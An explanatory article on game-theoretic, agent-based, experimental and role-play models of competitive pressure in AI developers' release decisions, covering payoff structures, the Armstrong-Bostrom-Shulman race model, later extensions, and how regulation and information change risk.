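# Simulating competitive pressure on AI developers' release decisions

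## What a release race is and how it can be simulated

In a release race, two or more AI developers each decide when a more capable system is safe enough to release, while watching what the others are about to do. A developer that would have tested for another month without competition may stop early because a competitor is close behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) called this a collective action problem, because companies would gain if they all developed AI responsibly, but competition weakens each one's incentive to do so. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) likewise warned that competitive pressure could lead companies to under-invest in safety.

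Experts still rate the problem as severe. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics" was among the five rated most severe. The term means that developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) if companies and governments carried on as they were. This figure is an average of opinions, not a measurement. Researchers build simulations because they can't rerun a real launch with the rival removed.

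### The decision

Suppose a developer has a finished model. Most of its safety tests found no problems, two gave results that the testers cannot yet explain, and a rival has announced a launch for next week. The release decision covers when to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. The developer has to decide how much more safety work to do, which could include rerunning the two tests, retraining the model or inviting outside testers. It also has to decide who gets the model. Internal use restricts it to the company's own staff. Limited access gives it to selected customers or researchers. General release opens it to the public through servers that the developer still controls. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

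These options are hard to rank from careful to reckless. Internal use keeps a model away from the public, but it can also conceal progress from rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms mathematically and finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that secretly breaks the restraint can build a lead before its rival reacts, and a longer delay makes doing so more tempting.

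Different people give a developer reasons to hurry. Customers want the better product, investors want growth, staff may want to see their work in use or may leave for whichever company is ahead, and a government may want its national champion to win. Competitive pressure is only the part of a developer's reason to hurry that comes from what rivals do or might do. If a customer would pay for the model today, the developer has a reason to release it even if it had no rivals. The prospect of losing that customer to a rival next week adds competitive pressure.

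The distinction limits what a study can show. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies, and every participant in every version faced a rival. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a rival's moves, but not how much more careful they would have been without a rival. The paper lists this constant competitive structure among its limitations.

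### Three games with the same two moves

In a simple version of the decision, two developers each choose Wait or Release without knowing what the other has chosen. Each developer's payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for it, all things considered. If both wait, each gets 3. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both release, each gets 1.

If the rival waits, the first developer gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases, the first developer gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both release and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both releasing is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 5 by releasing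 instead.

The game changes if the lone releaser gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers distrust a product launched over unresolved test results. Waiting is then the better reply to a rival that waits (3 against 2), while releasing is still the better reply to a rival that releases (1 against 0). This gives two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both release, and game theorists call it an assurance game or stag hunt. If a developer thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so waiting is better whenever *p* is above one half. If the lone releaser's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. Both developers still prefer mutual waiting, but each does better to release if it sees more than about a 9% chance that the other will.

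The third game keeps the original payoffs, except that each developer gets −5 instead of 1 if both release. Two rushed launches might, for instance, cause an accident that ruins both companies. A developer does better to release if its rival waits (5 against 3) and to wait if its rival releases (0 against −5), which makes this a game of chicken. If neither developer randomizes, the game has two equilibria. In each, one developer releases and the other waits, and each developer prefers the one in which it releases.

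Players can also randomise. This version of chicken has another equilibrium in which each developer releases with probability 2/7, and the disaster occurs about 8% of the time even though neither developer wanted it. The assurance game also has a randomised equilibrium, at the one-half threshold.

| Game | Both wait | One releases (releaser, waiter) | Both release | Nash equilibria without randomising | Greed | Fear |
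|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | Both release | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | Both wait; both release | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | −5, −5 | One releases, the other waits | 2 | −5 |

The last two columns use a distinction from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on how advanced AI systems might fail to cooperate. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting on someone who cooperates, and "fear" is what a player saves by defecting on someone who defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both, the assurance game has only fear, and chicken has only greed. The distinction matters for policy because it affects how a developer responds to reliable proof that its rival will wait. In the assurance game, that proof makes waiting the better choice. In the prisoner's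 dilemma above, it makes releasing more attractive by raising the gain from 1 to 2, and in chicken it makes releasing the better choice.

"Race" can therefore refer to several games, and writers disagree about which one AI developers are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in such dilemmas, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma view of the race to artificial general intelligence. It argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the game can differ between stages of the same rivalry. For example, building nuclear weapons resembles a prisoner's dilemma,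 while using them resembles a stag hunt.

*Against racing to AGI* also cautions that only the order of the payoffs deserves weight. The order is enough to find the equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice. But much of the practical dispute is about whether a developer needs to be 50% or 91% sure of its rival, and the order alone can't settle that.

Some race studies use none of these three. In a single round of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, two players who both chose Unsafe (faster development without precautions) earned 2 each, while two who both chose Safe (slower development with precautions) earned 1 each. Within a round, both players therefore do better if both choose Unsafe, but the harm comes later, through a risk that builds up with every Unsafe choice.

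### Who bears the risk

That risk was private, meaning that any loss, such as a failed product or a ruinous lawsuit, would fall only on the developer who took the risk. Many race models use private risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an early and much-reused model of a race for AI supremacy, in which players who skip precautions may suffer a personal setback and lose what they have earned. A large enough private risk can change the type of game. If every release in the original Wait or Release example had a 60% chance of wiping out the releaser's payoff, the average payoff would fall from 5 to 2 for a lone releaser and from 1 to 0.4 for each joint releaser. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

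A shared risk is the chance of a harm that also falls on rivals and the public, such as criminals using a model to shut down hospitals. To see the effect of sharing the risk, suppose instead that each release carries an expected loss of 0.8 points.

If the loss falls only on the developer that releases, a lone releaser gets 4.2, the developer that waited gets 0, and two releasers get 0.2 each. If the loss falls in full on both developers, the lone releaser still gets 4.2, but the one that waited gets −0.8, and two releasers get −0.6 each because each suffers from both launches. In both cases, releasing beats waiting by 1.2 points if the rival waits and by 0.2 if the rival releases. Developers who consider only their own payoff therefore behave the same way in both cases, but end up worse off when the loss falls on both. The calculation does not include the public's loss.

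Shared risk restrains a self-interested developer only when its own share of the damage is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh model this condition with two firms whose profits would both end permanently in a disaster. The disaster becomes more likely as the leading firm's capability gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they study. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and when the danger is high, only mutual restraint is. The firms consider only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to society.

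People may not behave like either kind of calculating agent when others could be hurt. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not test this.

### Five ways to simulate it

*To regulate or not* gives the standard reason for modelling these races. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict until its development is well advanced, so the data needed to determine them do not exist yet. Researchers have used five methods to model the races, which differ most in how much the designer decides before the players act.

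In a mathematical model of a release race, the designers fix nearly everything in advance. Fudenberg and Koh specify two firms, the speeds at which each can develop, a safety threshold that advances at a steady pace whatever the firms do, and a formula for profit. They then work out which strategies are equilibria and how these change as the danger grows. Because nobody makes a choice in such a model, it can reveal unexpected consequences of its assumptions but not unexpected behaviour.

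In an agent-based simulation, many simulated decision-makers act according to rules, and the designer observes the patterns that result. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) have each player follow one of two unconditional strategies, always Safe or always Unsafe. They fix the number of rounds, the extra speed gained by playing Unsafe, the chance that an Unsafe player is found out, and the network that determines who competes with whom. The simulation shows which strategy spreads through the population, but it can't produce a third because the agents have no way to invent one.

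In a human experiment the rules are just as strict, but people make the choices. Fernández Domingos and Han set the payoffs, the prize and the level of private risk, and let participants decide how to respond. A fourth method replaces the people with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the two-player rules of that experiment with models playing the companies, then extends the race to more than two companies. This method shows how a particular model behaves under a particular prompt. Whether people or companies behave that way is a separate question, and repeating the simulation does not help answer it. An essay on AI players in the defence magazine War on the Rocks notes that every run of one model carries the same biases, so a thousand runs measure that model precisely but do not remove its bias.

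Of the ways to simulate a release race, role-play games specify the least in advance. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative games, in which players pick from set moves and rules determine the consequences, from qualitative games, in which players describe what they would do and a moderator decides what happens as a result, a step called adjudication. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies, mixes the two. Its technical advances follow a fixed path, while players word their own policy actions, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

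Role-play is the only one of the five methods in which a team facing the two unexplained test results could propose an option the designer hadn't thought of, such as limiting access to hospitals. The drawback is that the result depends partly on the moderator's judgement. Language models can also play open-ended games, and Hogan and Brennen built software in which the models act as both players and moderator, so the last two methods already overlap.

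### Teaching, exploring and testing

Games that look alike can serve different purposes. Appleget, Kline and Burks, writing about military wargames, distinguish educational games, which produce better-educated players, from analytic games, which produce findings. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at the American research organisation RAND, describes the prisoner's dilemma as a classroom "mini-game" in which students make one decision from a handful of options in ten or fifteen minutes. The instructor designs the world they act in, and the game is meant to help them remember an idea. If a class plays Wait or Release and the game ends in mutual release, the students learn how those payoffs work, but the result isn't evidence about AI companies. Bartels also warns that players of looser role-playing games can end up firmly believing false things.

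Bartels distinguishes four types of games meant to inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works. An alternative conditions game compares the decisions players make under different circumstances. An innovation game looks for new options, and an evaluation game judges players' actions against a standard. Hogan and Brennen report a scheme that sorts the same four types by whether they aim to understand or address a problem, and by whether research on that problem is early or mature.

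A system exploration game about the release decision might bring together engineers, investors and regulators to find out where each thinks the pressure comes from. An alternative conditions game would give half the groups a rival launching next week and the other half no rival. An innovation game would ask the teams to invent an arrangement under which neither company would lose much by waiting, and an evaluation game would check whether players keep to a written release policy once the rival releases.

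The second of these comes closest to testing a hypothesis, which requires far more than exploring does. The War on the Rocks essay says a test needs controlled variables, enough runs for statistics and a specific claim to check, and that most of the self-described analytic wargames reviewed fall short. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not claim that Intelligence Rising meets this standard. They call it primarily a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures.

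A single study can contain evidence from both planned and unplanned analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that a higher private risk would make people choose Safe more often. Their planned comparison, between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. Their best-known result, that people turn to Unsafe when they fall behind or when the opponent has just chosen Unsafe, came from unplanned analyses, so it is a good hypothesis for the next experiment to test.

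RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes mathematical models that combine established knowledge to predict a system's behavior from exploratory models, which researchers use to reason about a system when much is uncertain. It notes that people often confuse the two. Existing models of release races are exploratory because there is so little data on real races. They can show that a certain level of danger would be enough to make two profit-seeking firms hold back, but not whether the actual danger has reached that level.

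## Mathematical models of a single race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race. In the model, several teams want to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can get there sooner by skimping on precautions. Each team decides once how careful to be. One team then wins, and its AI either works or causes a disaster that harms all of them. Later models let the teams wait and decide again, or make the winner or the danger uncertain, and some of the results reverse.

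### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability *c*, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If one team has capability 0.9, another has 0.7 and both choose a safety level of 0.5, the more capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.2. The other team could have won by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3.

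Once a team wins, only its safety matters. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

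Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. This maximum represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 0.1, the teams are so close in skill that a small cut in safety can outweigh any difference between them. If *µ* is 5, the average gap between two teams is about 1.7, and a team that drops all its precautions gains only 1 point.

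The model uses a single number, *s*, to represent every precaution, so it does not include limited access or open weights as options. For a developer with two unexplained test results, choosing *s* would mean deciding how much more work to do on them before release.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win with any safety level below *s* − *D*. Overtaking therefore gives the follower a payoff of almost *s* − *D*. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower gains by overtaking when

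*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can't choose a safety level above *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit and assume that the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the limit is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, because the follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would overtake, since doing so would raise its expected payoff from 0.25 to almost 0.3. With enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The leader takes this risk only because the follower might otherwise overtake. Halving the lead would have the same effect as doubling the enmity, and if the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

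Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over all possible leads. With two teams and *µ* = 1, small leads are more likely than large ones, and a lead of *D* has probability density 2(1 − *D*). If enmity is 0.5, the risk is 1 − 2*D* for leads up to 0.5 and zero for larger ones. The average is 5/12, or about 42%, which agrees with the paper's general formula.

### What the teams know about each other

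The paper compares this case with two others. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then chooses the same safety level *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

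In the other case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
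| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In all three cases, risk never rises when skill becomes more important, and it never falls when enmity increases. Complete ignorance is the safest case. Beyond that, knowing more doesn't always increase the danger, although the paper's abstract says it does. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. The body of the paper acknowledges this exception, which occurs when skill matters little and enmity is low.

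Secrecy is safer when skill matters a lot, that is, when *µ* is large. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, so a disaster requires a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is. The chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/*µⁿ* as *µ* grows. When every team knows all the capabilities, a disaster only requires the top two to be close, and the chance of that shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/*µ*.

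It also explains why adding teams, which usually raises the risk, can sometimes lower it. In the last two rows of the table, the risk falls from 3% to 1% when each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring lines of research where taking risks gains little. In 2013 they thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because the teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer that can compare its test results with a rival's now knows more than that.

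### What else haste could cost

In this model, the only drawback of cutting safety is a greater chance of disaster. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams would need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. If so, cutting precautions stops helping a team at some point, and even closely matched teams would keep some of them.

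*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its effort whether or not it wins. Because of this cost, only the most competitive teams find it worthwhile to take part, so the number of racers is likely to stay small. In most versions of the Armstrong model, fewer teams would mean less risk.

The model also has a single finish line, and its enmity term includes the value of crossing that line first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If a losing team could catch up within months, it would mind losing less, so enmity would be lower and the leader could be more careful.

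### When racers can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a series of decisions instead of a single one. Two states are developing a military technology, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of each period. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. At level 3, the technology is safe and reliable.

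A hasty deployment can also fail without causing a disaster, and the race may then continue. The payoffs are the same as in *Racing to the Precipice* with 1 subtracted from each: 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster. The results differ from that paper's because developers have the option to wait.

In the draft's model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in the Armstrong model with full information, a smaller lead always reduces safety or leaves it unchanged. A state stuck at level 1 can only deploy a technology it barely understands. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version more safely. In one of the draft's numerical examples, this cuts the chance of disaster from 11% to 1% per attempt.

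Catching up reduces the total risk only if the lagging state would otherwise have gambled on its cruder technology. It gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. If either condition fails, the state waits while it is behind, and the danger grows when it catches up and starts to deploy. If enmity is very low, neither state deploys until the technology is safe, so there is no risk whether or not the lagging state catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for a limited range of conditions and find similar results in numerical calculations over a wider range.

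The state that gambles because it is behind resembles the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study, who chose Unsafe more often after falling behind. Those participants risked only their own earnings, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from their model that outsiders should help the weaker state catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that its rival gives up. They say that reducing enmity may work better, and more enmity never lowers the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the weaker state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the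 states is neither too small nor too large.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

The same model shows how safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states can hold off. They deploy only if the weaker state catches up, and then they choose the version they understand better. If research reduces this risk to 16%, each state immediately deploys the most powerful version it has, because that is the only equilibrium when the risk is below about 17%.

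With the draft's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states respond to safer technology by using it more recklessly, which economists call risk compensation. Further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, since both states are already deploying the most powerful version and can't become more reckless.

Higher enmity makes this kind of backfire less likely. States that are desperate to win will use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the risk. Backfire is more likely between moderate rivals holding back because of the danger. For a release race, this suggests that a new safeguard is most likely to increase total risk when it removes only part of the danger from a model that developers have withheld out of caution. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers in this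 position might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially.

These figures are for the safest equilibrium at each level of danger. According to the draft, real rivals may fail to coordinate on it, so the actual risk could be higher.

### When the stronger team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score wins however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) instead assume that a lead in performance raises a state's chance of victory without guaranteeing it. They call a race more decisive if a small lead raises that chance more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

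This changes the effect of information. A state that learns its rival's capability may discover that the two are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case both cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the risk is lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. *Racing to the Precipice* models the extreme case, where even the smallest lead decides the race, and in that model knowing more about rivals was often harmful.

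Information can also correct mistaken beliefs about a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. If a developer is rushing because it wrongly believes a competitor is about to launch, accurate information would give it less reason to hurry. But accurate information could give a developer more reason to hurry if it had felt safely ahead and learns that its rival has almost caught up.

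### How many competitors

The models disagree most about what happens when more competitors join. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team knows exactly how much risk comes with each safety level. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) instead assumes a danger threshold whose location nobody knows. Players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity, and exceeding the threshold puts every player's survival at risk.

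In equilibrium, every player chooses the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be equilibria. If AI developers were in this position, persuading the more cautious companies to value winning less would not change the outcome. Polborn also finds that the danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors, and that players become less reckless as more join.

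Polborn also co-authored a model that gives the opposite answer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI (artificial general intelligence) then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, so a regulator can't use either to determine whether adding a sixth company to a race among five would make it safer.

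The 2026 model also identifies a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Suppose three equally matched firms are racing, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 30, so each firm's expected gain in that case is 10. Its overall expected payoff from racing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20, or −5. If one firm drops out while the other two carry on and the danger stays the same, its expected payoff is −10. Every firm would be better off if nobody raced, since each would then get 0, but no firm gains by dropping out on its own.

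In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds a similar result in a model of the United States and China. A catastrophe would hurt both states whichever of them deployed first, so the harm doesn't affect either state's decision about whether to move before the other. In both models, the argument is weaker if one competitor's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. In the three-firm example, dropping out becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to below 25%.

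In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to safer, slower development, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, proof that a rival would wait made releasing more attractive.

The effect of limiting firms' resources, such as computing power, also depends on whether there are more firms than the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. When there are more, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have enough resources to work on both safety and new capabilities.

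## Computer simulations of repeated races among many developers

In the models described so far, each team works out its best move from what it knows about the others. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts assume more simply in *To regulate or not* that developers copy whoever is earning more. Their model follows 100 developers who race repeatedly in pairs, and shows which strategy becomes most common. Later studies added networks, sanctions, rewards and pledges to this model but kept its payoffs and most of its assumptions.

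### What a developer earns in one race

A race takes *W* rounds at normal speed. In each round, a developer plays either Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs *c* and moves the developer one step towards the finish, while Unsafe costs nothing and moves it *s* > 1 steps. The two developers also share revenue of *b* each round, in proportion to their speeds.

A Safe developer therefore earns *b*/2 − *c* against a Safe rival and *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer earns *sb*/(*s* + 1) against a Safe rival and *b*/2 against an Unsafe one. The paper mostly uses *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, which gives these payoffs per round:

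| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays Safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1.0 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Developer plays Unsafe | 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2.0 |

Two Unsafe developers earn twice as much per round as two Safe ones. The Unsafe developers move at the same speed, so they split the revenue equally, and neither pays for precautions. If the race consisted only of these rounds, both developers would do better by choosing Unsafe.

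Each round in which a developer plays Unsafe adds to its risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability of disaster is *p* if it plays Unsafe in every round and *p*/2 if it does so in half of them. The first developer to finish wins a prize, *B*, which is much larger than one round's revenue, and two that finish together split it.

An Unsafe developer also has some chance of being detected in each round. If detected, it earns nothing that round, and a Safe rival takes all the revenue. With a 50% chance of detection, an Unsafe developer's average payoff against a Safe rival falls from 2.4 to 1.2, while the rival's rises from 0.6 to 1.8. The calculations below leave out detection unless otherwise stated.

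Suppose that a race takes 100 rounds at normal speed and the prize is 10,000, as in the paper's main examples. Two developers that always play Safe finish together and get 5,000 each from the prize. That is 50 per round, or 51 with the revenue from each round. A developer that always plays Unsafe against a Safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize. If it avoids disaster, it earns 152.4 per round, while its rival earns only 0.6. Two Unsafe developers earn 77 each per round if they avoid disaster. Multiplying the Unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the averages for a whole race:

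| Disaster risk (*p*) | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 60% and an assurance game when it is 90%. At 20%, each developer earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the other does, and both earn more when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe.

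### How a strategy spreads

After racing, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that developer's strategy. If the other earns *d* more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)). The number *β*, called the intensity of selection, sets how strongly the payoff gap affects this probability. When *β* is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the gap. With a gap of 10, it is about 52% when *β* is 0.01, 73% when *β* is 0.1 and almost 100% when *β* is 1. A developer can also copy one that earns less, but this is less likely.

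Developers occasionally switch strategy at random. If these switches are rare, the new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next switch. The researchers can therefore calculate how likely a single Unsafe developer is to convert a Safe population, how likely the reverse is, and what share of the time the population spends in each state. These results come from probability formulas, not from simulating individual developers' choices.

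In a large population, the strategy that earns more when half the developers follow each one is more likely to take over. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant. At a disaster risk of 60%, Safe developers in an evenly split population earn an average of 25.8 and Unsafe developers earn 45.9. Unsafe therefore spreads until everyone follows it and earns 30.8. Each developer that copies Unsafe sees it as an improvement, but they all end up with less than the 51 they would earn if everyone played Safe.

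### Where regulation helps and where it does harm

The prize is so large in these races that the revenue from each round hardly affects the result. Ignoring that revenue, two Safe developers earn *B*/2*W* each per round, and two Unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*. Mutual safety is better for the developers when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe is the risk-dominant strategy when *B*/2*W* is more than (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to

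*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When *s* is 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. The paper calls the range above 78% the compliance zone, where developers earn more by playing Safe and copying leads them to do so. The dilemma zone is between 33% and 78%, where developers would earn more if everyone played Safe, but Unsafe spreads anyway. The innovation zone is below 33%, where Unsafe spreads and developers also earn more from it. A bigger speed advantage raises both boundaries, to 67% and 89% if Unsafe development is three times as fast.

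Forcing every developer to play Safe would raise each developer's average payoff from 30.8 to 51 at a disaster risk of 60%, but lower it from 61.6 to 51 at a risk of 20%. At 90%, it would change little because the developers already play Safe. *To regulate or not* concludes that a regulator needs to know the risk and the speed advantage before it acts.

But the harm from regulation in this model is a loss to developers, because the paper measures social welfare by their average payoff, which leaves out customers and the public. The harm also depends on measuring payoffs per round. At a disaster risk of 20%, two Unsafe developers earn about 4,107 each from a race of 67 rounds, and two Safe ones earn 5,100 each from a race of 100 rounds. The Unsafe pair earn more per round only because their race is shorter. Measuring per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can start another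 race just as valuable. If the prize can be won only once and finishing sooner has no value of its own, the innovation zone almost disappears, because mutual safety then pays more at any disaster risk above about 0.6%.

### Longer races and more rivals

In a short race, developers can't protect themselves by retaliating. One strategy in the paper starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Such a conditional strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but here it leaves the boundaries unchanged. An Unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and both developers move at the same speed from then on, so the rival stays ahead and wins the whole prize.

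Detection doesn't help in a short race either, because it takes away only the revenue from each round, and a penalty has to affect speed or the prize to make a difference. The paper gets the same result with a harsher penalty, where a developer that is found out loses its revenue for many later rounds.

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, so the outcome depends on the revenue. The conditional strategy now works, because an Unsafe developer must compete for many rounds against a rival that has stopped playing Safe. With no detection, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over Unsafe when the disaster risk is above 25%, but two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones until the risk reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50%, developers can end up more careful than their own earnings justify, and the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking. It also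 finds that less monitoring can raise payoffs when the disaster risk is low. These payoffs don't include the public's losses, so the earlier reservation applies here too.

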